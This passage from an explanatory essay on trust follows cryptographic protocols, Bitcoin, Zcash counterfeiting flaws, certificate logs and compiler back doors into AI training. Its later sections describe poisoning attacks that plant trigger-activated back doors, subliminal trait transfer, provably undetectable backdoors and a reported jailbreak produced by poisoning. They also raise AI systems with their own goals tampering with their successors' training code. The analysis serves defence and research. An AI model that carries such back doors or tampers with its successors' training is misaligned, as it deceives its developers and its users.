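Once the total of 67 is public, the two colluders can subtract their own 12 and 30 to get Carla's 25. They could have done the same if a referee had announced the total, so the protocol still meets the standard. In a group of ten, two colluders would learn only the combined total of the other eight.

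The protocol assumes that everyone follows the instructions, even people who pool what they see. Cryptographers call such participants semi-honest, while malicious participants may depart from the instructions in any way. If Carla waits until the others have published 86 and 61, she can work out the total and then publish nothing, so that nobody else learns it. Or she can publish 33 instead of 20, and the others will believe the total is 80.

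A participant who loses a share also ruins the calculation. Adi Shamir published a remedy in 1979. Ana hides her 12 as the height where a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and she chooses the line's slope at random, say 40. Working this time modulo a prime number, 101, she calculates the line's heights at positions 1, 2 and 3, which are 52, 92 and 31, and gives one to each person. Two points determine a line, so any two people can recover the 12, but one point alone leaves every value possible. Ana can require more people to cooperate by using a curve instead of a line.

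As before, the participants can add numbers shared this way without exchanging messages. Multiplying is harder because the product of two lines is a parabola, which takes three points to fix, so the participants have to exchange messages to get back to a line. Three people hold one point each, which is just enough. More generally, this step works only if fewer than half of the participants collude. Any calculation a computer can do breaks down into additions and multiplications, so the participants can do any such calculation on shares.

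Lindell gives the classic thresholds for how many malicious participants a protocol can withstand, whatever the calculation:

| Dishonest participants | In a group of ten | What a protocol can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than a third | Up to 3 | Privacy, correct results, and a result for every honest participant |
| Fewer than half | Up to 4 | The same, if the group also has a broadcast channel, where everybody is sure to see the same message |
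| Half or more | 5 to 9 | Privacy and correct results, but the dishonest can stop the protocol, perhaps after learning the result themselves |

In the bottom row, the system is fail-secure, since it may refuse to answer but never gives a wrong answer.

These protocols were only theory for about twenty years, and they are still slower than an ordinary calculation. In 2017 the Boston Women's Workforce Council used one to compute pay statistics for 166,705 employees at 114 companies.

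### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

Carla was able to cheat because she saw the other sums before she published hers. A commitment prevents this by working like a sealed envelope. Once Carla hands it over, she can't change what's inside, and nobody else can read it until she opens it.

To commit to her 20, Carla hashes it together with a long random number, using a one-way function, and publishes the result. To open the commitment, she reveals both numbers, and the others repeat the calculation to check that the result matches. The random number, like the salt in a password file, stops Ben from hashing all hundred possible sums to see which one matches. If everyone commits before anyone opens, Carla can't adjust her sum to fit the others. But she can still commit to a wrong sum or refuse to open her commitment.

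To rule out the wrong sum, the others need evidence that she added correctly, and she doesn't want to show them her shares. A zero-knowledge proof solves this kind of problem. It convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson published one of the simplest in the 1980s. The prover claims to have coloured a map with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match. Some maps can't be coloured this way, and for large maps it is very hard to find out. One round goes like this:

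1. The prover shuffles the colours at random, so that everything red might become blue, and commits to each country's new colour in a separate envelope.
2. The verifier picks one border at random.
3. The prover opens the envelopes of the two countries on either side of it.
4. The verifier checks that the openings match the commitments and that the two colours differ.

They then repeat this with a new shuffle and new envelopes. If the prover has no valid colouring, at least one border must be wrong in every round, so on a map with 20 borders the verifier has at least a one in 20 chance of catching the cheat each time. The chance that a cheating prover survives 300 rounds is at most 0.95³⁰⁰, or about one in five million.

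The verifier learns nothing about the real colouring. In each round she sees two different colours in random order, which she could have picked herself. Because the prover reshuffles the colours each round, she can't piece the colouring together from many rounds.

Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson also showed that one can turn any statement with a quickly checkable proof into a colouring puzzle like this. Carla could therefore prove that she added her shares correctly. Practical systems use faster methods with much shorter proofs, but the prover still does most of the computation and the verifier only has to run a quick check.

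### How Bitcoin replaces a bookkeeper

A digital coin is only data, so its owner could send copies to two people. Banks prevent this by keeping the accounts. In 2008 someone using the name Satoshi Nakamoto published *Bitcoin: A Peer-to-Peer Electronic Cash System*, a design that replaces the bank's accounts with a public list of payments. Thousands of computers, called nodes, keep copies of the list. Owners sign their payments, and every node checks the signatures and rejects any coin that its owner has already spent.

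The nodes also have to agree on the order of payments. If Ana signs the same coin over to both Ben and Carla, both signatures are genuine and only the earlier payment should count. If each node had one vote, one person could control the outcome by setting up a million nodes, so Nakamoto made influence depend on computing power instead.

Computers called miners gather recent payments into a block and add the hash of the previous block. They try one number after another in the block until the block's hash falls below a target. Together, the miners take about ten minutes on average to find a number that works, and a node can check it almost instantly. The successful miner earns new coins and fees. The nodes accept the valid chain of blocks that took the most work, so an attacker who wants to alter an old payment must redo the work for its block and every later block faster than everyone else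 adds new blocks.

If the attacker controls a share *q* of the computing power, less than half, and honest miners control the rest, *p*, the chance of ever catching up from *z* blocks behind is (*q*/*p*)ᶻ. For an attacker with 10 percent who is six blocks behind, this is (1/9)⁶, or about one in 530,000. Nakamoto also allowed for blocks that the attacker mines secretly while the victim waits, which raises the chance to about one in 4,000. An attacker with 30 percent would still succeed about 4 percent of the time after ten blocks, and one with more than half would always succeed eventually. Even then, the attacker could only reverse their own payments and shut out other people's. Spending other people's coins would still require the owners' signatures.

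Bitcoin users therefore depend on the software and on honest miners controlling most of the mining power. All nodes must agree on every byte, because the chain splits if two versions of the software disagree. In response, the *btc-verified* project aims to prove parts of Bitcoin correct in Lean.

In August 2010, someone exploited an arithmetic bug to create about 184 billion bitcoins, although the rules allow only 21 million. The amounts were public, so users noticed within hours. Developers released corrected software, and miners built a new chain without the bad block.

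### What goes in the referee's place

Bitcoin's signatures and Carla's commitment each rest on a hardness assumption, the assumption that no one can solve a certain mathematical problem in a reasonable time. These assumptions are unproven, but many capable people have tried and failed to break the methods. That is much better evidence than most companies can give of their own honesty. Someone could still succeed, and a large quantum computer would break Bitcoin's signatures.

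Limits on collusion are assumptions about people. If one company runs all three computers in a secret-sharing protocol, it can read everything, and three companies running the same faulty software can all fail for the same reason. The number of dishonest or failed computers a protocol can tolerate also depends on the security policy. Szabo describes mixes, which are chains of computers that pass on messages so that nobody can trace the sender. One honest computer in the chain is enough to protect the sender's privacy, but every computer has to work for the message to arrive.

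Some protocols also need a setup ceremony before anyone can use them. Zcash, launched in 2016, is a currency like Bitcoin except that users can hide who paid whom and how much. Each hidden payment carries a zero-knowledge proof that the payer owned the coins and created no new ones. The original proof system needed public parameters computed from a secret random number. Anyone who knew that number could forge proofs and create coins without being noticed. Six people in different places generated the number together, so users did not have to trust one company to delete it.

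A simplified version shows why one honest participant is enough. Start with 2 and calculate modulo 23, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 23:

- The first participant secretly picks 3 and publishes 2³, which is 8.
- The next one picks 5 and publishes 8⁵, which leaves 16.
- The last one picks 7 and publishes 16⁷, which leaves 18.

The result is 2 raised to the power 3 × 5 × 7, or 105, though nobody revealed their own number. If the last participant destroys the 7, the others know only that the secret is a multiple of 15. Anyone could find it here by trial and error, but nobody knows a practical way to do so with numbers as large as the real ones. Users of Zcash therefore had to believe only that at least one of the six participants had kept their number safe and deleted it. One participant used the pseudonym John Dobbertin and turned out years later to be Edward Snowden. Users who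 had no reason to trust him could disregard him, as long as they trusted one of the others.

### Two counterfeiting flaws in Zcash

Even if everyone in the Zcash ceremony had been honest, a stranger could still have counterfeited coins. Electric Coin Company (2019), the business behind Zcash, explained the flaw after fixing it. The ceremony's method, taken from a 2014 research paper, mistakenly produced extra values that no user needed. Anyone who had them could turn a proof of one statement into a valid-looking proof of another. They weren't in the file that Zcash users received, but they were in the ceremony's transcript, which the company had put online.

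Ariel Gabizon, one of the company's cryptographers, found the mistake on 1 March 2018 while tidying up a presentation for the next day (Hackett, 2019, *Zcash Discloses Vulnerability That Could Have Allowed ‘Infinite Counterfeit’ Cryptocurrency*). The 2014 paper had no security proof of its own and relied mainly on its similarity to an earlier method. Company cryptographers had since tried to write a proof but also missed the flaw.

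Four people then kept the discovery secret. They took the transcript down, said someone had deleted it by accident, and hid the repair in an upgrade that took effect on 28 October. The company disclosed the discovery in February 2019. The secrecy was reasonable because an early announcement would have invited counterfeiters. But for almost eight months, users of a currency designed to avoid trusted parties depended on four people without knowing it.

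In 2022 Zcash added Orchard, a pool of hidden coins with a proof system that needs no ceremony. Users no longer had to trust the ceremony's participants, but they still had to trust the code. When someone spends a hidden coin, they publish a serial number computed from the coin and a secret key, and the network rejects any serial number it has seen before. The proof is supposed to show that the payer used the right key. According to GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-ww9q-8r59-xv46* (2026), the code for one multiplication let the payer supply a value but didn't tie it to the value the rule was about. A cheat could use a wrong key, get a new serial number and spend the same coin again.

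*The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* (Wilcox, McGee and Hornby, 2026) reports that Taylor Hornby found the flaw on 29 May 2026 with the help of Anthropic's Opus 4.8, released the day before. The flaw had existed for four years. On a private test network, Hornby's exploit created unlimited counterfeit coins.

The advisory gives a narrower account of the damage. Zcash's turnstile rule counts the coins going into and out of each pool and lets no more out than went in. A counterfeiter could therefore have created any number of coins inside Orchard without increasing the total supply outside it. The loss would have fallen on other Orchard users, because the counterfeiter could have withdrawn their coins before they did.

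Wilcox and colleagues think that nobody exploited the flaw, mainly because expert reviewers had missed it for years and developers fixed it within days. They add that users shouldn't have to rely on this opinion. The cryptography can't show whether they are right, because Zcash's privacy makes a coin's second spending look like any other payment. Schneier on Security's *Critical Zcash Vulnerability Found and Fixed* (2026) calls this fragility the fundamental reason blockchains are a bad idea. That conclusion is too broad, because Bitcoin's transactions are public and everyone could see the counterfeit bitcoins of 2010.

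The repair again changes what users have to trust. Zcash's developers have built a new pool, Ironwood, and Zcash (2026) describes its proof code as formally verified. zkSecurity's *Audit of Zcash* reports that a Lean verification gives the auditors high confidence that the code matches Zcash's written specification, though they warn that they didn't examine every component equally. Under the Ironwood plan, coins could no longer circulate inside Orchard and would have to leave through the turnstile. Bitcoinist's *Zcash Founder Says Ironwood Will Verify ZEC Supply On Day One* quotes Zooko Wilcox arguing that anyone running a node could then check the usable supply, even if Orchard contains counterfeits. Users would still depend on the specification and the turnstile's code, but both are easier to inspect than the past behaviour of unknown people.

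They would also depend on whoever changes the rules. The Block's *Zcash's major network upgrade NU7 goes live on mainnet* (2026) reports that an upgrade on 5 November abolished the only payment format that worked with Zcash's oldest hidden pool. About 12,224 coins, worth some 15 million dollars at the next day's price, were still in the pool, and their owners can no longer spend them. Developers wrote the new rule, and the people running nodes installed it.

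### Keeping the third party and watching it

No protocol has made certificate authorities unnecessary, because somebody has to check that a key belongs to a particular bank, and a computer can't calculate that. Protocols can instead make it hard for the authority to misbehave in secret.

In the summer of 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued more than 500 false certificates. One covered Google's websites, so anyone who held it and controlled part of the network could pose as Gmail and read what people typed. Google had never been DigiNotar's customer, but browsers accepted a certificate for any site from any authority on their lists, so a break-in at any one authority put every site at risk.

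DigiNotar discovered the break-in in July. It revoked the false certificates it found but missed the one for Google, and it didn't warn the public. The news came out at the end of August, after a user in Iran reported a warning from the Chrome browser, which had a built-in list of Google's real keys. Fox-IT, the security company that investigated, found signs that about 300,000 internet addresses had encountered the false Google certificate, nearly all of them in Iran. Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists, and it was bankrupt before the end of September.

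Google engineers responded with Certificate Transparency, and Ben Laurie, Adam Langley and Emilia Kasper published its specification in 2013. An authority sends each new certificate to public logs run by several organisations. Each log returns a signed promise to list the certificate, normally within a day. Since 2018 Chrome has rejected new certificates without these promises, and Safari has a similar rule. Site owners can search the logs for certificates they never ordered.

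The log's operator could cheat too, so the design lets others check the log. The operator hashes the certificates in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash represents the entire log. Changing any entry would change that final hash. To show that a certificate is in a log of a billion entries, the operator sends only about 30 hashes, because halving a billion 30 times leaves about one. A similarly short proof shows that today's log contains everything in yesterday's. An operator could still show different logs to different people, who would have to compare what they received to catch it.

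The logs have exposed mistakes. In September 2015, Google found a certificate for google.com that Symantec, then one of the largest authorities, had issued without permission during testing. After further problems, Chrome stopped accepting Symantec's certificates.

However, the logs don't stop an authority from issuing a false certificate, and log operators don't check whether certificates are genuine. A false certificate with the right promises works until someone notices it and gets browsers to reject it, so someone has to watch the logs. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian authority called Fina issued twelve certificates without permission for 1.1.1.1, the address of a service run by the internet company Cloudflare. The certificates were in the public logs, but Cloudflare learned of them only in September 2025 and admitted that its monitoring had failed.

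The threat of exposure deters an authority that could lose its business more than an intruder who needs a false certificate for one afternoon. But DigiNotar's intruder had the false Google certificate for about seven weeks. With logs in place, he would have had to use it without the logs' promises to publish it, in which case Chrome would have rejected it, or publish it where Google could have found it within about a day.

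### Conditions for removing the third party

Participants can replace a trusted third party with a protocol only if they can state the task exactly. "Add these three numbers modulo 100" is exact, and so is "accept no coin that its owner has already spent". "Certify only the real bank" isn't, because it depends on facts outside the protocol. The stated task must also match what the designers want. In Orchard, the proofs were valid for the rule in the code, but that rule was weaker than the one the designers intended.

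Checking must also take little computation. A node can verify in a moment work that took all the world's Bitcoin miners ten minutes, so ordinary users can check the whole list of payments on their own computers. If checking took as much computation as mining, most of them would leave it to a company, which would then be a trusted third party. The effort of checking is also a central difficulty when rivals want proof of each other's AI computations, or when a weaker judge has to decide a debate between AI systems, both of which later sections discuss.

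The parties who share the trusted third party's job must be independent of one another, but the protocol can't enforce this. Bitcoin miners often join pools to even out their income, and the pool's operator decides what goes into their blocks. In June 2014 one pool, GHash.io, briefly reached about half of all mining power. Some miners left, and the following month its operators promised to stay below 40 percent of mining power, so for a while Bitcoin's users relied on a company to keep its promise.

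## Can a system be trusted if the process that built it cannot be inspected?

A computer runs the binary that a compiler makes from the source code programmers write, so a person who has read all of a program's source code still hasn't seen what runs. Hardly anyone reads binaries, so the compiler belongs to the trusted base of every program it translates. The seL4 researchers removed the compiler from their trusted base with a further proof, but very little software has such a proof.

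### Thompson's compiler

*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) showed how much damage a dishonest compiler could do. Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, had given the text as a lecture when he accepted the Turing Award in 1983 (Coffee, 2004, *Reflections on Thompsons Reflections*).

Programmers write the C compiler in C, so they need the existing compiler to produce the next one. Thompson began with a harmless consequence of this. Suppose they want the abbreviation \v to stand for the character with code 11. They write the number 11 into the compiler's source and compile it. In the next version they can replace the 11 with \v, because the compiler they just built translates \v into 11. From then on the number appears nowhere in the source, yet every new compiler inherits it from the one before.

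A back door, meaning a hidden way in, can pass down the same way. In outline:

1. The attacker changes the compiler's source so that whenever it compiles the Unix login program, it adds a password that lets the attacker in as any user.
2. Anyone reading the source would notice this, so the attacker adds another change. Whenever the compiler compiles a new copy of itself, it inserts both changes.
3. The attacker compiles the altered source once and installs the resulting binary as the official compiler.
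4. The attacker restores the original source.

Anyone who now reads the source of the login program or the compiler will find nothing wrong. If they recompile the compiler from its clean source, the installed binary puts both changes back.

Wheeler (2010) reports in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* that Thompson tried this on another group at Bell Labs, where he worked. He also altered the tool that displays a binary's instructions so that it would hide the added code. Karger and Schell had described the idea before the lecture, in a 1974 security review for the US Air Force, and Thompson credited an Air Force document that he could no longer find.

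"You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself," Thompson concluded. He added that he could equally have attacked a lower-level program or the processor's built-in code, where a back door would be even harder to find. Taken literally, his advice would rule out every computer in use, since nobody writes all their own software and builds their own chips. But one weakness of his attack is that it relies on everyone using descendants of the same compiler.

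### Diverse double-compiling

Henry Spencer suggested in 1998 that a different compiler could expose the attack. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) developed this into a full method, with a formal proof and trials. The simplest case requires a suspect compiler, A, the source code it supposedly came from, and a second compiler, T, from elsewhere.

1. Compile the source with A and check that the result is an exact copy of A. A corrupted compiler passes this check too, but a failure shows that the tester hasn't reproduced the conditions under which A was built.
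2. Compile the same source with T. The result, B, has different instructions from A because T translates differently. But if T translated correctly, B behaves exactly as the source says.
3. Compile the source again, this time with B.
4. Compare the result with A, bit by bit.

The two should match because a program's output shouldn't depend on which compiler built it. Two compilers will turn a program that prints 2 + 2 into different instructions, but both versions will print 4. Likewise, B and an untampered A are two versions of the same compiler, so they should produce the same binary from the same source. If A contains Thompson's changes, it has instructions that don't come from the source, and the binary from step 3 lacks them.

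Anyone using this test must rely on T, the machines that run the test, the program that compares the files, and the way they obtained those files. Wheeler calls these "trusted" when there are good grounds for confidence in them, which is closer to what security engineers mean by "trustworthy". The test also requires that T can compile the source and that the compiler the source describes is deterministic, meaning it always gives the same output for the same input.

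The trusted compiler, T, can be slow and can even contain back doors, as long as they don't affect how it compiles the source of A, the compiler being tested. To fool the test, an attacker would have to make T recognise A's source and insert the same changes as A. An ordinary mistake in T will probably cause a mismatch, which gives a false alarm rather than a false pass. This makes the comparison more reliable than the voting in N-version programming, where versions that share a mistake can outvote the correct one.

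Wheeler tested the method on GCC, a large and widely used compiler, with Intel's compiler as T. At first the results didn't match. After a long search, he found that GCC's build procedure, which was documented as rebuilding everything, copied one library from an earlier round of compiling, so the finished compiler contained output from two compilers. After he corrected the procedure, the binaries matched bit for bit. He also tested a small Lisp compiler that contained a deliberate back door, and the comparison exposed it.

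A match shows only that the binary corresponds to the source, so somebody still has to read the source of every version for back doors. Wheeler describes an attacker who adds a self-reinserting back door to the source of version 2 of a compiler and deletes it from the source of version 3. If the developers compiled version 3 with version 2, the version 3 binary has the back door although its source is clean. Someone who read only the oldest and newest source would miss it.

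### Reproducible builds

Most people download binaries that someone else compiled. An attacker who controls the machine that compiles them can add a back door without changing the source or the compiler's files. In *reproduce.debian.net*, Levsen (2026) defines a build as reproducible if anyone with the same source, build environment and instructions can recreate the binary bit for bit. The Reproducible Builds project (2026), which promotes the practice, wants several outsiders to be able to agree on whether someone compromised a build.

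When two honest builds of a program differ, the cause is usually mundane. Many programs record when they were compiled or the name of the folder they were in. Volunteers for Debian, a widely used version of Linux, have spent more than ten years removing such differences. In May 2026, Levsen reported that a rebuilding service had recreated 97.2 percent of the packages for ordinary PC processors in Debian's next release. That month *bits from the release team* (2026) announced that Debian would no longer let new packages into the next release if nobody could reproduce them, or updates if they made a reproducible package unreproducible. Gevers (2026), in *Re: bits from the release team*, added that maintainers could ask for exceptions.

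Reproducibility helps only if somebody rebuilds the software and users learn the result. *Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* (2025) notes that much important software is already reproducible but very few independent verifiers exist. Levsen knew of five or six rebuilding services for Debian. He asked his audience to set up more, because otherwise they would be putting all their trust in him.

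Rebuilding alone would not expose Thompson's attack, because everyone who rebuilds a program with the same corrupted compiler gets the same back door, and their results agree. The two methods work better together: diverse double-compiling checks the compiler, and reproducible builds then let many people check what the compiler produced. Neither method finds flaws in the source code itself, and Levsen stresses that insecure software stays insecure when someone reproduces it.

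### Training has no source code

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that nobody writes by hand. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them repeatedly. In pretraining, the adjustments make the model better at predicting the next piece of text in a huge collection. In later stages, they make it imitate chosen examples or get higher scores from a grader (a program, model or person that rates its answers).

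| | Building a program | Training a model |
|---|---|---|
| What goes in | Source code, libraries, a compiler | Data, reward signals, training code, earlier models, random numbers |
| What comes out | A binary | Weights |
| Where the intended behaviour is written down | In the source code | Nowhere in full |
| Evidence that nobody tampered | Bit-for-bit match after rebuilding | Bit-for-bit match, if someone can repeat the training exactly |

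Earlier models appear in the table because developers use them to write training examples, score answers and write code. They correspond to the old compiler that is used to build a new compiler.

If a developer made training exactly repeatable, an outsider with enough computers could rerun it and get identical weights. This would be a reproducible build, and it would show that these inputs produced this model. The outsider would still need to know whether the inputs were safe. One of the models in the poisoning study below trained on 260 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. Reading nonstop at 300 tokens a minute, a person would need about 1,650 years to get through them, and still could not work out how the model would behave.

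Diverse double-compiling doesn't transfer to model training either. If a second team trained a model on the same data with its own software, the two sets of weights would differ, and no later step should make them identical. The teams could compare how the models behave, which might reveal tampering in one team's software, but both models would have learned whatever an attacker had put into the data.

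Banerjee and Aarne (2026) argue in *AI Integrity* that a security tool can flag a suspicious change to a program's code, but poisoned training examples become part of what the model has learned and leave no obvious mark in the finished weights.

### Poisoning a model with 250 documents

Data poisoning means planting material in a model's training data so that the model learns something its developer didn't intend. Attackers can use it to create a back door, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Ordinary tests rarely contain the trigger, so they are likely to miss the back door. Developers take much of their pretraining text from the public web, where anyone can publish.

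Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training text. Since larger models train on more text, this would make them harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested the assumption. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, and it pretrained 72 models from scratch:

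- The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights, and each trained on about 20 tokens per weight. At the two smaller sizes, the researchers also trained models on half and on twice that amount.
- They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. The documents taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase.
- They trained every combination three times.

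The researchers then measured how much less predictable a model's writing became after the trigger. On their scale, an increase of more than 50 meant the text had clearly broken down. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, producing increases of more than 200. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of its training tokens.

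In smaller experiments, the team taught an existing model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and taught other models to obey harmful requests they would normally refuse. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data.

An inspector would have little chance of finding 250 poisoned documents by sampling. If the clean documents averaged 1,000 tokens, the largest model's training text would contain about 260 million of them. An inspector who read a million documents at random would have only about a 62 percent chance of coming across even one poisoned document, and might not recognise it.

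The study is strong evidence that a back door doesn't get harder to plant as models grow from 600 million to 13 billion weights. Many current models are much larger, so Banerjee and Aarne go beyond the evidence when they take it to suggest that a few samples can poison a model of any size. Gibberish is also a fairly harmless behaviour, which Souly and colleagues chose because they could measure it without further training. Developers normally train a pretrained model further, and in the German experiment, more training on clean text slowly weakened the back door, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poison.

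Banerjee and Aarne describe one case outside the laboratory. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, working alone, placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used to train its R1 model. Users could then get past the model's safety restrictions. The trusted base of a model trained on the public web therefore includes everyone who publishes there, unless a filter reliably removes what they planted, in which case it includes the filter.

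### Traits that pass between models

A filter can also fail because nothing in the data looks wrong. In a 2025 experiment described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), Cloud and colleagues instructed a "teacher" model to love cats and then had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded any answer containing anything but numbers and separators, and trained a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes named cats, although its training examples contained neither the instruction nor the word "cat".

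Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning. They found it in several OpenAI models and in Qwen2.5-7B, a small, freely available model from Alibaba.

Nief and colleagues studied when a trait passes to a student model. They trained each student on 10,000 number sequences, then asked it 50 questions, 100 times each. For most students they used LoRA, which saves compute by leaving the original weights unchanged and learning a small correction to add to them. A setting called the rank limits how complex the correction can be. The trait passed on best at a middling rank, which varied from one animal to another. It did not pass on when the researchers adjusted all the weights instead.

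The effect also depended on the standing instructions the model saw before each question. Qwen normally named wolves in 8.9 percent of its answers. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, at the best rank, it named them in 50.4 percent of answers when the standing instructions were the same as in training, and in 12.9 percent when there were none.

Nief and colleagues conclude that the effect is a fragile by-product of LoRA. That is a fair description of the small models they examined, but they couldn't test whether it also applies to OpenAI's models because the company hasn't published how its training service works.

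Even a fragile effect matters to a developer, because LoRA is a common method and the filter in these experiments was about as strict as possible. As with the code 11 in Thompson's harmless example, the student got something from its predecessor that no reader could have found in the number sequences. A developer who trains on another model's output should therefore count that model as part of the trusted base, even after removing everything that looks suspicious.

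### Back doors that nobody can detect

Someone outside the company can only add documents to the training data, but a dishonest company that does the training has more power. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that such a company can sometimes hide a back door from everyone.

In one example, a bank hires a company to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, in this case loan applications to approve or refuse. The bank tests it on past applications and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it get any refused application approved by changing a few insignificant digits in the amount requested. It could sell this service to applicants.

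Write *h* for an honestly trained classifier and *h̃* for one with a back door. Imagine a test *D* that examines a classifier and answers 1 if it suspects a back door. The back door is undetectable if, for every test that runs in a feasible time,

|Pr[*D*(*h*) = 1] − Pr[*D*(*h̃*) = 1]| is negligible.

The test flags honest classifiers about as often as dishonest ones. The difference between the two rates is "negligible", meaning that it shrinks extremely fast as the secret key gets longer.

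Goldwasser and colleagues gave two kinds of construction, with different assumptions:

- **Digital signatures.** The company can add a back door to any classifier by making it respond to a valid signature concealed in the details of an input. Someone who can only submit inputs and look at the answers can't find a single one on which the altered classifier differs from the original. This holds as long as nobody can forge the signatures. The guarantee doesn't cover people who can examine the classifier's code or weights.
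- **Doctored random numbers.** The inspector may examine the weights, the training data and even the random numbers used in training, and still can't tell. The company runs the agreed training method on the agreed data, but chooses the supposedly random numbers in a special way. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems, such as one about grids of points called lattices, are too hard to solve in a feasible time. It covers only specific, simple methods, including one called Random Fourier Features and networks with a single hidden layer.

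If its mathematical assumptions hold, the theorem about random numbers shows that no general method of inspecting weights can be guaranteed to detect back doors in every kind of model. The theorem doesn't cover large language models trained in the usual way, so it doesn't show that a back door could be hidden as completely in one of them.

An attacker who can only poison the training data can't hide a back door's rule this well. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that if training on a set of examples teaches a model to recognise the attacker's triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and learn the rule behind the triggers.

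In Kaneko's experiments on four language models, when the secret rule was easy to learn, the attacker's back door worked and the defender could recover the rule. When the rule was based on a hard mathematical problem, both attacker and defender did no better than chance. But the defender needs examples already labeled as triggers or harmless inputs, and usually has no triggers until somebody finds the back door. The result is therefore about working out a back door's rule and doesn't help with discovering that one exists.

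### Removing a back door without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes methods that remove any back door without first checking for one. It compares them to washing your hands without first looking for germs.

Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100, and someone may have rigged it to give a wrong answer to 38 + 45. Instead of asking that question, the user picks a random number, say 71, and asks three others:

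1. 38 + 71, which gives 9.
2. 45 − 71, which gives 74.
3. 9 + 74, which gives 83, the correct answer.

The 71 cancels out. The attacker can't prepare for the questions because they depend on a number the user chose at random. If the program is wrong on a random 15 percent of questions, all three answers in an attempt are right about 61 percent of the time (0.85³). With numbers large enough that questions rarely repeat, the majority answer from 101 attempts is right about 99 percent of the time.

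The method works because addition has a known structure, so the user can work out one answer from others. Goldwasser and colleagues proved similar results for classifiers and other models when the true answers are close to certain simple functions, such as linear or polynomial ones. They assume only what the user can check about the suspect model, such as its accuracy. But nobody has such a formula for good legal advice or a well-written program, and Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence for real systems.

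Cruder remedies have weaker guarantees. A user could train a suspect model a little further to try to disrupt the back door, as the extra clean text did in the German experiment, but the 2022 paper shows that its signature-based back doors can survive such training. A user could also add random noise to each input, but the noise has to be larger than the attacker's changes, and an attacker who expects this can make bigger changes.

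### Proving what went into a model

If inspecting the finished weights can fail, a developer could instead offer evidence about the training. One kind, called a proof of training data, is meant to convince a verifier that particular data and code produced particular weights.

The simplest step is to keep good records, and Banerjee and Aarne want developers to keep auditable ones of which data they used and where it came from, along with logs that nobody can alter. A developer could also publish a cryptographic commitment to its data and code before training, so that it couldn't swap them later without getting caught. Neither step shows that the developer used those files and no others.

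Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues consider a stronger approach, in which the trainer also proves cryptographically that it carried out the computation correctly. The back doors that are hardest to detect alter only the random numbers used in training, so the proof would have to cover those too. The verifier could supply the numbers, the trainer could prove that it had drawn them properly, or several servers could generate them together. If several servers did, only one would need to be honest, as in the Zcash ceremony.

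Producing the proof takes considerably more computation than the training itself. This is already a serious obstacle for small models and would be a much larger one for a leading language model. Goldwasser and colleagues consider it a more serious limit that the method is much harder to apply when the client is paying for expertise and leaves the company to choose the data and training method. It suits a client who has specified the training exactly and only needs someone else's computers. Anyone who buys access to a commercial language model is leaving those choices to the company.

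Even a perfect proof would show only that the listed data produced the weights. If the list included 250 poisoned documents, the proof would be valid and the back door would still be there. The proof would at least let investigators trace the problem once someone noticed it, and identify other models trained on the same documents. It would also rule out a secret swap of the weights, as a reproducible build does for a program.

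### Models that help to build their successors

Anthropic reported in June 2026, in *When AI builds itself*, that its model Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company accepted into its own software in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. This self-reported figure doesn't show how much of the code is used to train new models, or how carefully people read it before accepting it.

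To the extent that Claude writes training code, Anthropic is in a similar position to programmers who use one compiler to build the next. A mistake or deliberate change by one model could affect its successor, which would then write code for the model after that. Banerjee and Aarne include AI systems with their own goals among the likely attackers of future models, along with governments, company insiders and terrorist groups.

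Training code is easier to inspect than Thompson's compiler binary. His back door survived in the binary after he removed it from the source, whereas a model that tampers with training code has to leave the change in the source while training runs. But the weights keep the effect after someone deletes the change, as in Wheeler's example of the back door in version 2. Developers therefore need to keep and review the exact code that ran, including any fixes made during the run, rather than a tidied version.

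The choice of reviewer also matters. If Claude reviews code that Claude wrote, the check resembles recompiling a suspect compiler with itself, a test that a corrupted compiler passes. Another company's model would be a better reviewer, just as T was a better check on A. But models from different companies often make the same mistakes, and a review has no equivalent of Wheeler's last step, where a single differing bit shows that something is wrong.

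A developer could make the review easier by keeping the critical code small. People could write or closely read the parts that select the data, calculate the rewards and save the weights, while AI systems write the charts, test reports and other tools around them. This works only if those tools can't reach the data or the weights, so the developer has to confine them as the photography club's volunteer confined the thumbnail program. The software that updates the weights can't be confined this way, because it has to change them.

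None of these measures would settle whether a particular model has back doors, so Banerjee and Aarne also recommend AI control, in which developers accept that they may never be certain, monitor the model in use, and block harmful actions as they occur. The monitoring software then has to catch whatever the checks on training missed.

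## What is trusted when an AI model is tested?

Nobody can tell how a model will behave by inspecting its weights or training data, so developers run it and watch what it does. They use the results to decide whether to release the model and which safeguards it needs, so a wrong result can lead to an unsafe release.

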